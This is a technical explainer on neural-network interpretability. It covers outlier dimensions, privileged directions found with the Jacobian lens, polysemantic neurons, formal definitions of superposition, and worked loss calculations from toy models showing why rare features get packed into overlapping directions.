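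*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the models behind this result differed in architecture as well as optimiser. Other evidence for Muon is weaker. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, but the differences were small. The type of attention may also matter. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), kurtosis exceeded 30 in parts of Qwen2.5, a standard transformer, but stayed below 10 in models with linear attention, which omits the softmax and takes less compute. I think the evidence that Adam causes outliers is strong, but that Adam is not their only cause in large models.

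### What the outlier axes do

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models. They had each model predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They counted an axis as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% in the layer on at least half of the passages. Pythia-12b, an open model with 5,120 residual axes, had 36 outliers.

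Setting the 36 axes to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, whereas removing 36 random axes had almost no effect. It also increased the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 axes, the model predicted 195 different tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the passages. The outlier axes therefore push the model towards common words, which is a sensible default, and the other axes can outweigh them when a rarer word fits better.

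Five of the eight models followed this pattern. Removing the outlier axes lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point in OPT-13b and Gemma-9b. It lowered Stable-12b's accuracy by 19 points, but the model's predictions became less varied, so its outliers seem to do something else.

None of this suggests that a single outlier axis stands for a concept, such as French text. In most of the models, the axes act as a group to make common words more likely. Although a trained model may rely on them, models can learn to predict text equally well without them, as the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues did. (Large values also have a disproportionate effect on PCA, whatever they mean.)

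A second kind of extreme value, called a massive activation, occurs only on particular tokens, such as punctuation marks. It can be a thousand times the average, and a model typically has four or fewer. Researchers have linked massive activations to attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens that attract a lot of attention. Sinks may let an attention head add nothing when its output would not be useful. Park and colleagues found that attention sinks remained in their outlier-free model, so a model can have sinks without extreme values.

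### Directions that are special because of what they carry

A direction that isn't an axis can also be special because later layers use it in a particular way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for such directions in Anthropic's Claude models using a method they call the *Jacobian lens*. They measure how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final stream, at the same token and at later ones. They average the resulting matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian, over a thousand prompts to get J. Multiplying the unembedding W_U by J gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "soccer" now or later.

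These directions are compatible with the symmetry argument. Rotating the whole model by R changes J to RJRᵀ and W_U to W_U Rᵀ, so their product becomes W_U JRᵀ. Each direction rotates with the stream, and its dot product with the stream is unchanged. An outlier axis, by contrast, no longer lines up with a coordinate axis after a rotation. The vocabulary also has more tokens than the stream has axes, so the directions can't all be perpendicular.

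Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of the Jacobian-lens directions are meaningfully active at a time, together accounting for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether this small part matters, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its representation of the item into a part made up of a few Jacobian-lens directions, typically 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Before the model answered, they replaced one of these parts with the matching part for another item. Replacing the small part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

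That contrast is less surprising than it looks, because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's output. In an explanatory article, *J-Space* (2026) describes a more informative experiment. Researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The model must therefore carry information about the language in other directions too. The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

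In an August 2026 post on LessWrong, Guda proposes that the direction of the token the model is about to predict is also privileged. This direction is a row of the unembedding matrix, and it changes whenever the prediction does. Guda finds that it lies at 84 to 87 degrees to the directions along which activations vary most. Angles this close to 90 degrees are expected by chance, since two random directions in a space with 4,096 axes are typically about 89 degrees apart, though Guda considers the result striking.

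Guda also removed the predicted token's direction from the activations, sorted the remaining directions by variance and scrambled some of them while the model wrote. Scrambling the directions with the most variance changed the text after 1.17 tokens on average, compared with 5.63 for the next group and 22.86 for a random set. However, scrambling high-variance directions changes the activations more, so this ordering might appear even if the predicted token's direction had no special role. Guda acknowledges that the random set is not a clean control, and proposes repeating the geometric comparisons with other tokens' directions to show whether the prediction matters.

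## Polysemantic neurons, spread-out features and superposition are different things

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features and *monosemantic* if it responds to only one. Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, but either can occur without the other. A neuron can be polysemantic in a layer that has more neurons than features, and features can be in superposition in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

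### Two features in two neurons, and then three

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, French text and mentions of dogs. If each feature has its own neuron, the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now turn both directions by 45 degrees, which gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons have the value 0.71 on a French text, and they have the values −0.71 and 0.71 on a text about a dog. Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. (ReLU neurons can't be negative, so these would have to be neurons in a gated MLP, or the numbers would have to be changes from an average value.)

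The layer still has only as many features as neurons. Because the two directions are perpendicular, the dot product of the activations with (0.71, 0.71) recovers the French feature without interference from the dog feature. Rotating the activations back by 45 degrees gives each feature its own neuron again. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of coordinates, while the angles between feature directions do not.

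In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) store three features (red, green and blue) in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Since rotations preserve angles, no rotation gives each colour its own neuron.

The colours are still readable if only one or two of them are present. Pure red gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 along the three directions, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, leaving only red. Red and green together give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right colours at half their strength. A better method could restore the full strength, because each point in the plane corresponds to only one mixture of at most two colours. No method works when all three colours are present, because different mixtures can then have the same activation vector. A dark red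 with the values (1/3, 0, 0) has the same vector as a salmon pink with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3), and white has the same vector as black.

### Four properties

Elhage and colleagues sort such cases by four properties, which they present as increasingly strict:

- **Decomposable.** One can describe the activations in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on each other's values. Without this, nobody could understand a network piece by piece.
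- **Linear.** Each feature has a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes.
- **Not in superposition.** If W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, WᵀW is invertible. This means that no direction is a weighted sum of the others, so there can't be more features than dimensions.
- **Aligned with the axes.** Each feature direction lies along an axis, so one can read the features straight off the neurons. This requires a privileged basis.

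The two features turned by 45 degrees have every property except alignment. The three colours are decomposable and linear, but they are in superposition. Elhage and colleagues expected decomposability and linearity to be widespread in real networks, and the other two properties to hold only sometimes.

The term "distributed representation", which is common in neuroscience, blurs these differences. Suppose sixteen objects combine four shapes with four colours. Giving each object its own neuron takes sixteen neurons, while giving each shape and each colour its own neuron takes eight. A binary code takes only four, but it becomes ambiguous if two objects appear at once. People call both shorter codes distributed, although only the binary code risks interference to represent more items than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that every neuron can help represent every input without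 superposition, as long as the feature directions are perpendicular.

### A definition with a tolerance

The condition on WᵀW doesn't say whether anyone can recover the features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a stricter definition that does. It uses a *decoder*, which is any map from an activation vector to an estimate of each feature's value. If feature i has the value f_i and the decoder's estimate is g_i, the quality of the estimate is

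R_i² = 1 − E[(f_i − g_i)²] / Var(f_i)

where E is the average over the data and Var is the variance. A perfect decoder has an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. For a chosen tolerance ε, a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. A single decoder achieves R_i² ≥ 1 − ε for every feature in the set.

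The pair turned by 45 degrees fails the first condition. Whether the three colours meet the second depends on how rare they are. Suppose each colour is present at full strength with probability p, independently of the others, and is otherwise absent. The ReLU decoder then makes mistakes only when at least two colours are present, and its R² is 1 − p(1 + p)/(2 − 2p). This equals 0.995 when p is 0.01 and 0.25 when p is 0.5.

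A decoder without the ReLU does worse on rare colours. The best linear decoder has an R² of 2/3 however small p is, because the interference always accounts for the same share of the variance. Prieto and colleagues call superposition *linear* if a linear decoder meets the tolerance and *non-linear* if only a non-linear decoder does. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a p of 0.01, the colours are in non-linear superposition. So a feature may be present even if a linear decoder fails to find it.

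Linear superposition is easier when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, to encode which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage from Wikipedia. The directions for the twelve months were not perpendicular to each other, but a linear decoder recovered the month features with an R² of 0.98. Interference between correlated features can even help. The word "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually correct. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but its R² for the word was above 0.5 in real passages because related words provided evidence for it.

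The two definitions can classify the same features differently. If two features lie at 60 degrees to each other in a plane, a linear decoder can recover both exactly. Prieto and colleagues count them as in superposition because they overlap, but Elhage and colleagues don't, because two dimensions are enough for two features. Overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a layer holds more features than dimensions.

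Shi and colleagues add a measure called the *packing degree*, which is the largest number of features that together meet both of Prieto's conditions, divided by the number of dimensions. The rare colours have a packing degree of 1.5, and the pair at 60 degrees has a packing degree of 1. In one word autoencoder with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition, or about 5.7 words per dimension, though they used a loose threshold of 0.5.

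A packing degree is only meaningful if we specify which decoders are allowed. With only linear decoders, the packing degree of the colours falls from 1.5 to 0. With no restriction, the packing degree can be too high. For example, features that are always 0 or 1 could all share a single dimension if their directions were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, since a decoder could read their sum as a binary number. But a single neuron in the next layer couldn't recover most of those digits.

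Shi and colleagues also define the *superposition benefit* as the lowest average squared error that perpendicular directions can achieve in the same number of dimensions, minus the lowest error that the overlapping directions can achieve. It is positive if overlap helps. For independent features, whether overlap helps depends on how rarely they occur together. Both measures assume that the feature directions are known, but in a language model researchers have to estimate them first.

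### Why a neuron responds to unrelated things

Some polysemantic neurons are unavoidable in a layer with more features than neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, discusses two other explanations for polysemantic neurons. Noise during training, such as randomly switching neurons off, may lead a network to store features redundantly across several neurons. Features may also be rotated away from the axes, as in the 45-degree example.

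Rotation is the obvious explanation for mixed responses in the residual stream, but it explains less about ReLU neurons. If two features can only raise neurons from zero, their directions have no negative entries. Such directions are perpendicular only if no neuron responds to both features, so a neuron that responds to both is evidence that the directions overlap.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, as Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) and a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*. They trained an autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. Each input contained one feature, and a penalty on the hidden activations discouraged the network from using many neurons at once.

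Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature has a single neuron, usually the one where its starting weight was largest. With m neurons, two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative and the output ReLU removes it, so training does not push them apart.

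There are about n²/2 pairs among n features, and half of the collisions involve opposite signs, so about n²/(4m) of the m neurons should end up with two features. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula. It predicts 64 shared neurons when there are 256 neurons, and 4 when there are 4,096, or sixteen for every feature. The expected number falls to one only at about 16,000 neurons.

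These shared neurons don't fit the order of the four properties. Both features lie along an axis, one in the positive direction and one in the negative, yet they are in superposition under either definition. The packing degree is still at most 1, because the layer never has more features than neurons. The result also depends on the training data, because if two features occurred together, their opposite values would cancel and training would tend to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues accept that this matters but expect unrelated features to occur together only rarely.

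Finally, a neuron that seems polysemantic may respond to one thing that people don't recognise. A neuron that responds to chess, lawsuits and boxing looks polysemantic until someone notices that all three are contests between two sides. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a neuron as clearly polysemantic if it combines features that are independent in the process that generates the data. Experimenters can make features independent in a toy model, but nobody knows the process that generates real text.

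The explanations predict different things about the feature directions and about what would happen in a wider layer.

| Explanation | Feature directions | Effect of adding neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Perpendicular | None, unless training also starts to favour the axes |
| More features than neurons | Overlapping, with a packing degree above 1 | Removes the need to share once each feature can have a neuron |
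| Accident of initialisation | Some pairs overlap although there is room | Sharing declines slowly, as n²/4m in the toy model |
| Unrecognised common property | A single direction | The neuron may stay as it is |

Lecomte and colleagues also suggest a way to separate two features that share a neuron by accident. They would copy the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy would take over one feature. They don't know whether one can tell from the trained weights alone that the sharing was accidental.

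To test for an unrecognised common property, one could write a description of the neuron and check whether it predicts the neuron's values on new text. The test should include weak responses, since Elhage and colleagues found toy neurons whose strongest responses were nearly all to one feature but whose weaker responses were to a mix of features. Even a plausible description needs testing because, according to Shi and colleagues, a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns among the texts that most activate random directions about as often as for trained neurons. Shi and colleagues add that no one has measured how much rotation, noise and superposition each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

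### Are features really directions?

Both definitions of superposition assume that each feature has a direction, which doesn't fit days of the week well. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and looked at the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the right order.

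They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude could count as two separate features, because knowing one might tell you little about the other. On a circle, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

The models also use these circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Engels and colleagues moved the model's representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activation vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday on the circle than "very late on Monday" does.

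Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is still linear in one sense, since it lies in a plane that a network can read with dot products. They propose that activations are sums of many features that each occupy a few dimensions, with little overlap between different features' subspaces. They found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

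Features are harder to count when they form a circle. A circle for the days of the week could consist of seven overlapping directions, one for each day, or of two numbers that give a position in the week. Only the first would be superposition, because it fits seven features into a plane. Prieto and colleagues call these *presence-coding* and *value-coding*, and suggest checking whether the pattern matches how often the features occur together. The months in their autoencoder formed a circle that matched, since the names of neighbouring months often appear in the same passage.

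For comparison, they trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, from which a linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it had not seen with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinates and averaging out the rest of the activations reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing the coordinates reduced it to 22%. The weekday circle in Mistral could have either origin, because neighbouring days may well occur together in text and the model also does arithmetic with them.

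In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) presents a more direct challenge using steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He used gradient descent to find a single vector that, at four different strengths, steered a language model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. He also found two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task. So lengthening a vector doesn't always strengthen the same feature, and adding two vectors doesn't always combine their effects.

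A network could behave like this if one neuron became active when the reading along a vector exceeded 1, and a second neuron, which cancels the effect of the first, became active when the reading exceeded 2. A small push along the vector would then have a different effect from a larger one.

One objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects, and a vector with thousands of coordinates gives such a search a lot of freedom. The linear formula describes what the model adds to its activations, and the search doesn't show that the model ever adds these vectors. Hewitt replies that vectors from sparse autoencoders or from averages of activations are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. He also cites recurrent networks that learned a nonlinear, onion-like representation of position without such a search, although these are less similar to language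 models. He allows that some definitions of "natural" might exclude his examples, and that some directions may be truly linear. A useful next test would be to check whether his vector appears in activations on ordinary text, and whether its meaning there also changes with its strength.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) gives another reason for caution about steering. Shukla made steering vectors for 950 concepts with four methods and checked whether each vector contained the sparse autoencoder's feature for the same concept. At most 0.4% did, which was no better than chance. Either the steering vectors or the autoencoder's features could be at fault. But if steering reveals little about how a model represents a concept, then Hewitt's counterexamples are weaker evidence, and so are the many steering successes that people cite in favour of linear features.

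The symmetry argument doesn't depend on any of this, because rotating the weights leaves the outputs unchanged whether or not features are directions. The argument for superposition requires many features to be linear, but not all of them, and it already assumes that networks read them nonlinearly. The three colours, for example, are readable only because of the ReLU. The circles are a bigger problem for this argument than the steering vectors, because they make it uncertain how many features a set of directions represents, and superposition is a claim about that number.

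## Why rare features reward packing: the loss calculation

Because experimenters choose the features of a toy model, they can calculate whether superposition lowers its loss. The case for expecting it in trained networks has four premises:

1. There are more useful features than dimensions.
2. Each feature is absent on most inputs.
3. The part of the network that reads the features is nonlinear.
4. Training minimises the average error over the data.

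A network that leaves a feature out makes an error every time the feature occurs, whereas packing it in along an overlapping direction causes an error mainly when two overlapping features occur together. If features are rare, two of them occur together far less often than one occurs alone, so packing has the lower average error.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a network small enough to analyse by hand. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely. The network squeezes x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

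h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction w_i of feature i, so h is the sum of feature directions from the linear picture. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives a reading for each feature, which is the dot product of h with that feature's direction, and the bias b adds a constant to each reading. If only feature i is present, its reading is |w_i|² x_i + b_i. Every other feature j gets a reading of (w_j · w_i) x_i + b_j, although the correct reading is zero.

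Training minimises the average of

Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. In a language model, importance would correspond to how much a feature helps to predict the next token.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues had the network represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

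### Why a linear network never packs

Without the ReLU, none of this happens. Elhage and colleagues adapt a result by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, which gives a loss of the form

Σ I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_j · w_i)²

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the first sum *feature benefit*, and it falls to zero as each direction reaches length one. The second sum is interference, which grows with any overlap between two directions, positive or negative.

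With two equally important features and a single dimension, w_1 and w_2 are numbers, and the loss simplifies to 1 + (1 − r)², where r = w_1² + w_2². The lowest possible loss is 1, which the network can reach by storing one feature and dropping the other. Storing both at full length, as 1 and −1, gives a loss of 2. Storing both at a length of 0.71 gives 1 again, so sharing the dimension gains nothing. With n equally important features in m dimensions, the loss can't go below n − m, which the network reaches by keeping m features and dropping the rest.

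With a linear readout, making features rarer doesn't favor packing them over dropping them. The readout gives a nonzero value for an absent feature whenever an overlapping one is present, so rarity reduces the loss from packing and the loss from dropping by the same factor.

A ReLU removes this false value if it is negative. Other nonlinear functions can also suppress interference. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) studies a similar network that raises each reading to an odd power instead. Cubing, for example, leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but shrinks a reading of 0.3 to 0.027.

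### Two features in one dimension

With the ReLU back in place, we can calculate the loss of each strategy exactly. Both features have importance 1, and each is present independently with probability p.

**Dropping one.** Let the directions be 1 and 0. The network reconstructs the first feature perfectly. For the second it can only output a constant, and the best constant is the feature's mean, p/2. The average squared error is then the variance. The square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so x² averages p/3 overall, and the variance is

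p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

**Storing both in opposite directions.** Let the directions be 1 and −1, with no bias. Then h = x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If neither feature is present, both outputs are correctly zero. If one is present, the network reconstructs it exactly, and the ReLU sets the other output to zero.

Errors occur only if both are present. Suppose their values are 0.7 and 0.2. Then h is 0.5, and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2. In general, both outputs are wrong by the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two random numbers exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t), and its square averages

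∫ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

where t runs from 0 to 1. Two such errors add up to 1/3, and both features are present with probability p², so the average cost is p²/3.

| Strategy | Average error | p = 0.9 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature and guess its mean | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| Opposite directions, linear readout | 2p/3 − p²/2 | 0.195 | 0.062 | 0.0066 |
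| Opposite directions, ReLU | p²/3 | 0.270 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Packing has less error than dropping when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4. Dividing by p and rearranging gives 7p/12 < 1/3, so p must be below 4/7. At p = 0.1, packing has about a ninth of the error of dropping, and at p = 0.01 about a hundredth. The linear readout has twice the error of dropping at every p.

The threshold rises from 4/7 to about 0.58 if the network makes both directions slightly longer than one, which slightly reduces the loss from packing. The distribution of the feature values matters more. Shi and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1. Packing then gives a loss of 2p², and dropping a feature gives a loss of p if the network outputs zero for it, so the threshold is 1/2. If the network outputs the mean instead, the loss from dropping is p − p² and the threshold is 1/3.

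A different kind of toy network gives a similar answer. The network in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its features, which are independent and have a mean of zero. Shi and colleagues explain that sharing dimensions can reduce this network's loss if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is present with probability p, and uniform between −1 and 1 when present, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6.

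### Unequal importance and frequency

Suppose the second feature has importance I, with I at most 1. The sensible feature to drop is now the second, which costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Packing costs p²/6 for the first feature and I·p²/6 for the second. Comparing the two, packing wins if

p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

The threshold is again 4/7 for I = 1. It falls to 0.16 for a feature one tenth as important as its partner, and to about 0.02 for one a hundredth as important. So a less important feature has to be rarer to justify interfering with a more important one.

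Packing can reduce the loss even when features have very different frequencies. If two equally important features have probabilities p_1 and p_2, packing them gives a loss of p_1p_2/3, while dropping the second gives p_2/3 − p_2²/4. Dividing both by p_2 shows that packing gives the lower loss when p_1 + ¾p_2 < 1. A feature with a probability of 0.01 can therefore share a dimension with one that is present 90% of the time, although the loss is only about a tenth lower than if the rarer feature were dropped.

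### More than two features

With more features, Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by how many features are present:

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L_0 + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L_2 + …

Here L_k is the total loss over all the ways in which exactly k features can be present. For the opposite pair above, L_0 and L_1 are zero and L_2 is 1/3. With five features and a p of 0.05, about 77% of inputs have no features, 20% have one and only 2% have more. L_0 and L_1 therefore matter most when p is small enough. L_0 only penalises positive biases. If the feature that is present has a value of 1, its contribution to L_1 has almost the same form as the linear loss:

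Σ I_i (1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_j · w_i + b_j)²

The important difference is the ReLU in the second sum, which prevents negative interference from adding to the loss as long as only one feature is present. This is why the network tends to put features in opposite directions.

In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid all positive overlap with each other, and m opposite pairs reach this limit. Storing more features creates some positive interference, which a negative bias can reduce. In a pentagon, for example, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31. A bias large enough to cancel this interference would also erase any feature with a value below 0.31. The trained networks instead have a slightly negative bias and longer directions to make up for the lost signal.

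### The switch between dropping and packing

At p = 4/7 the two strategies have the same loss. As p drops below this value, the best direction for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1, although the loss changes continuously. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

Elhage and colleagues checked this calculation against trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied p from 1 to 0.01 and the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, training ten networks for each combination. Each network represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, and the boundaries between these outcomes resembled the calculated ones. Results were similar for three features in two dimensions.

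In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. He found that when both features are common and important, there is another solution, in which both directions are about 0.71 and the network represents the features identically. Both outputs are the average of the two values, giving a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Dropping one feature and outputting its mean would give the same loss, but a network without biases can't do that, so it does better by mixing the features. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly, so not every boundary in the diagram is sharp. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions.

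*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the experiment with larger networks. With as many dimensions as features, every feature got its own dimension at all seven levels of sparsity, so rarity alone didn't cause packing. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of the features already shared dimensions at a p of 0.7. This is earlier than the pair calculation predicts, perhaps because mixtures like McGrath's also count as sharing. With four or eight times as many features as dimensions, the switch to sharing came at a p of about 0.4.

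A network can pack features so that they overlap and still leave some out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls this partial representation and distinguishes it from full representation, in which the network leaves none out. Both can occur when all features are equally important.

### The shapes that features form

In their best-known experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The squared length of a feature's direction is about 1 if the network stores the feature and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the stored features. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per stored feature. As the features became rarer, this number stayed at 1 and then at 1/2 over wide ranges of p, instead of falling steadily as one would expect. At 1/2, the features were in opposite pairs, the densest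 arrangement without positive interference.

Elhage and colleagues also measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets, its *dimensionality*:

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

Here ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. In a triangle of unit directions, each feature has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the other two. The squares of these sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so D_i is 2/3. In the experiment, the dimensionalities clustered at a few such fractions.

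| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The network splits its 30 dimensions into small blocks at right angles to each other, and each block contains one of these shapes. Five features in three dimensions, for example, can form a triangle and a pair perpendicular to it, which use 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 dimensions. Each feature can interfere only with the few others in its block. Many of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem from physics, which is to find how electric charges on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other.

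Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly a quirk of their toy model, since they seemed "too elegant to be true". The shapes do depend on the set-up. Shi and colleagues report that the network that computes squares tends to form one large block instead of many small ones.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) proved why such regular shapes appear when the features' dimensionalities add up to exactly m, the largest total possible. They also trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the total was close to m throughout. When it equals m, the features divide into perpendicular blocks, and the directions in each block form a *tight frame*. This means that their squared dot products with any unit vector in the block add up to the same number λ, so no part of the block is more crowded than another.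 A feature's dimensionality is then |w_i|²/λ, which again gives 2/3 for the triangle, where λ is 3/2.

This explains the family of shapes well, but Ivanov and colleagues observed full use of capacity in experiments and did not prove that training leads to it. They saw small deviations when features were very rare. In the most extreme case in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, with 160 features in 20 dimensions and a p of 0.01, each feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08. These add up to only about 13 of the 20 dimensions, so the theorem would not apply, although the network still reconstructed its input with low loss.

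### Features that occur together

So far the features have been independent. More generally, let q be the probability that both features of a pair are present. Opposite directions then give a loss of q/3, since errors occur only when both are present. Merging the features into one direction, as in McGrath's solution, gives a loss of p/3 − q/4.

If the features never occur together, q is zero and opposite directions add no loss, however common each feature is. If they always occur together, q equals p. The loss is then p/3 for opposite directions but only p/12 for merging, because the average of the two values is a good guess for both. Opposite directions give a lower loss than merging when q/p is below 4/7, which means the second feature is present in fewer than four sevenths of the cases where the first one is.

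Trained networks follow the same logic. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions and two pairs of features. If the features in a pair never occurred together, the network put them in opposite directions. If they always occurred together, it made them perpendicular and let features from different pairs overlap instead. Three such pairs didn't fit this way, so the network put the two features in each pair side by side. With even less room, a network merges them into their first principal component. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular, and almost all the overlap was between groups.

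Correlations between input features also affect whether separately trained networks pack the same features together. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between feature directions in ten networks trained on the same kind of data. The correlation between two networks' angles was 0.17 to 0.18 when the input features were uncorrelated, 0.25 to 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 with what the paper calls global correlations. Finding the same two features on the same neuron in several models therefore doesn't show that they are a single feature.

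Correlations between features can reduce the need for a nonlinear readout, as with the month names in Wikipedia text. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on twelve features arranged in a ring, where neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

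Language models usually train with *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so training does not only minimise error. Storing features with the ReLU method needs weights with a squared length of about 1 per feature, so the total is about the number of stored features. A linear projection onto m dimensions has a total of only m. Weight decay therefore favours arrangements in which correlated features help reconstruct each other. In the Wikipedia autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained, words with related meanings formed clusters when there were 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but came back when they added weight decay.

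### Do the premises hold in a language model?

Elhage and colleagues usually gave all features the same frequency, which is unrealistic. They also trained networks that stored five features in a pentagon, with p = 0.05, and varied the frequency of one feature. The other four moved away from it as it became more common and closer as it became rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and stored the rest as two opposite pairs. Unequal frequencies thus distort the shapes and change which features the network stores, but they don't stop it from packing features.

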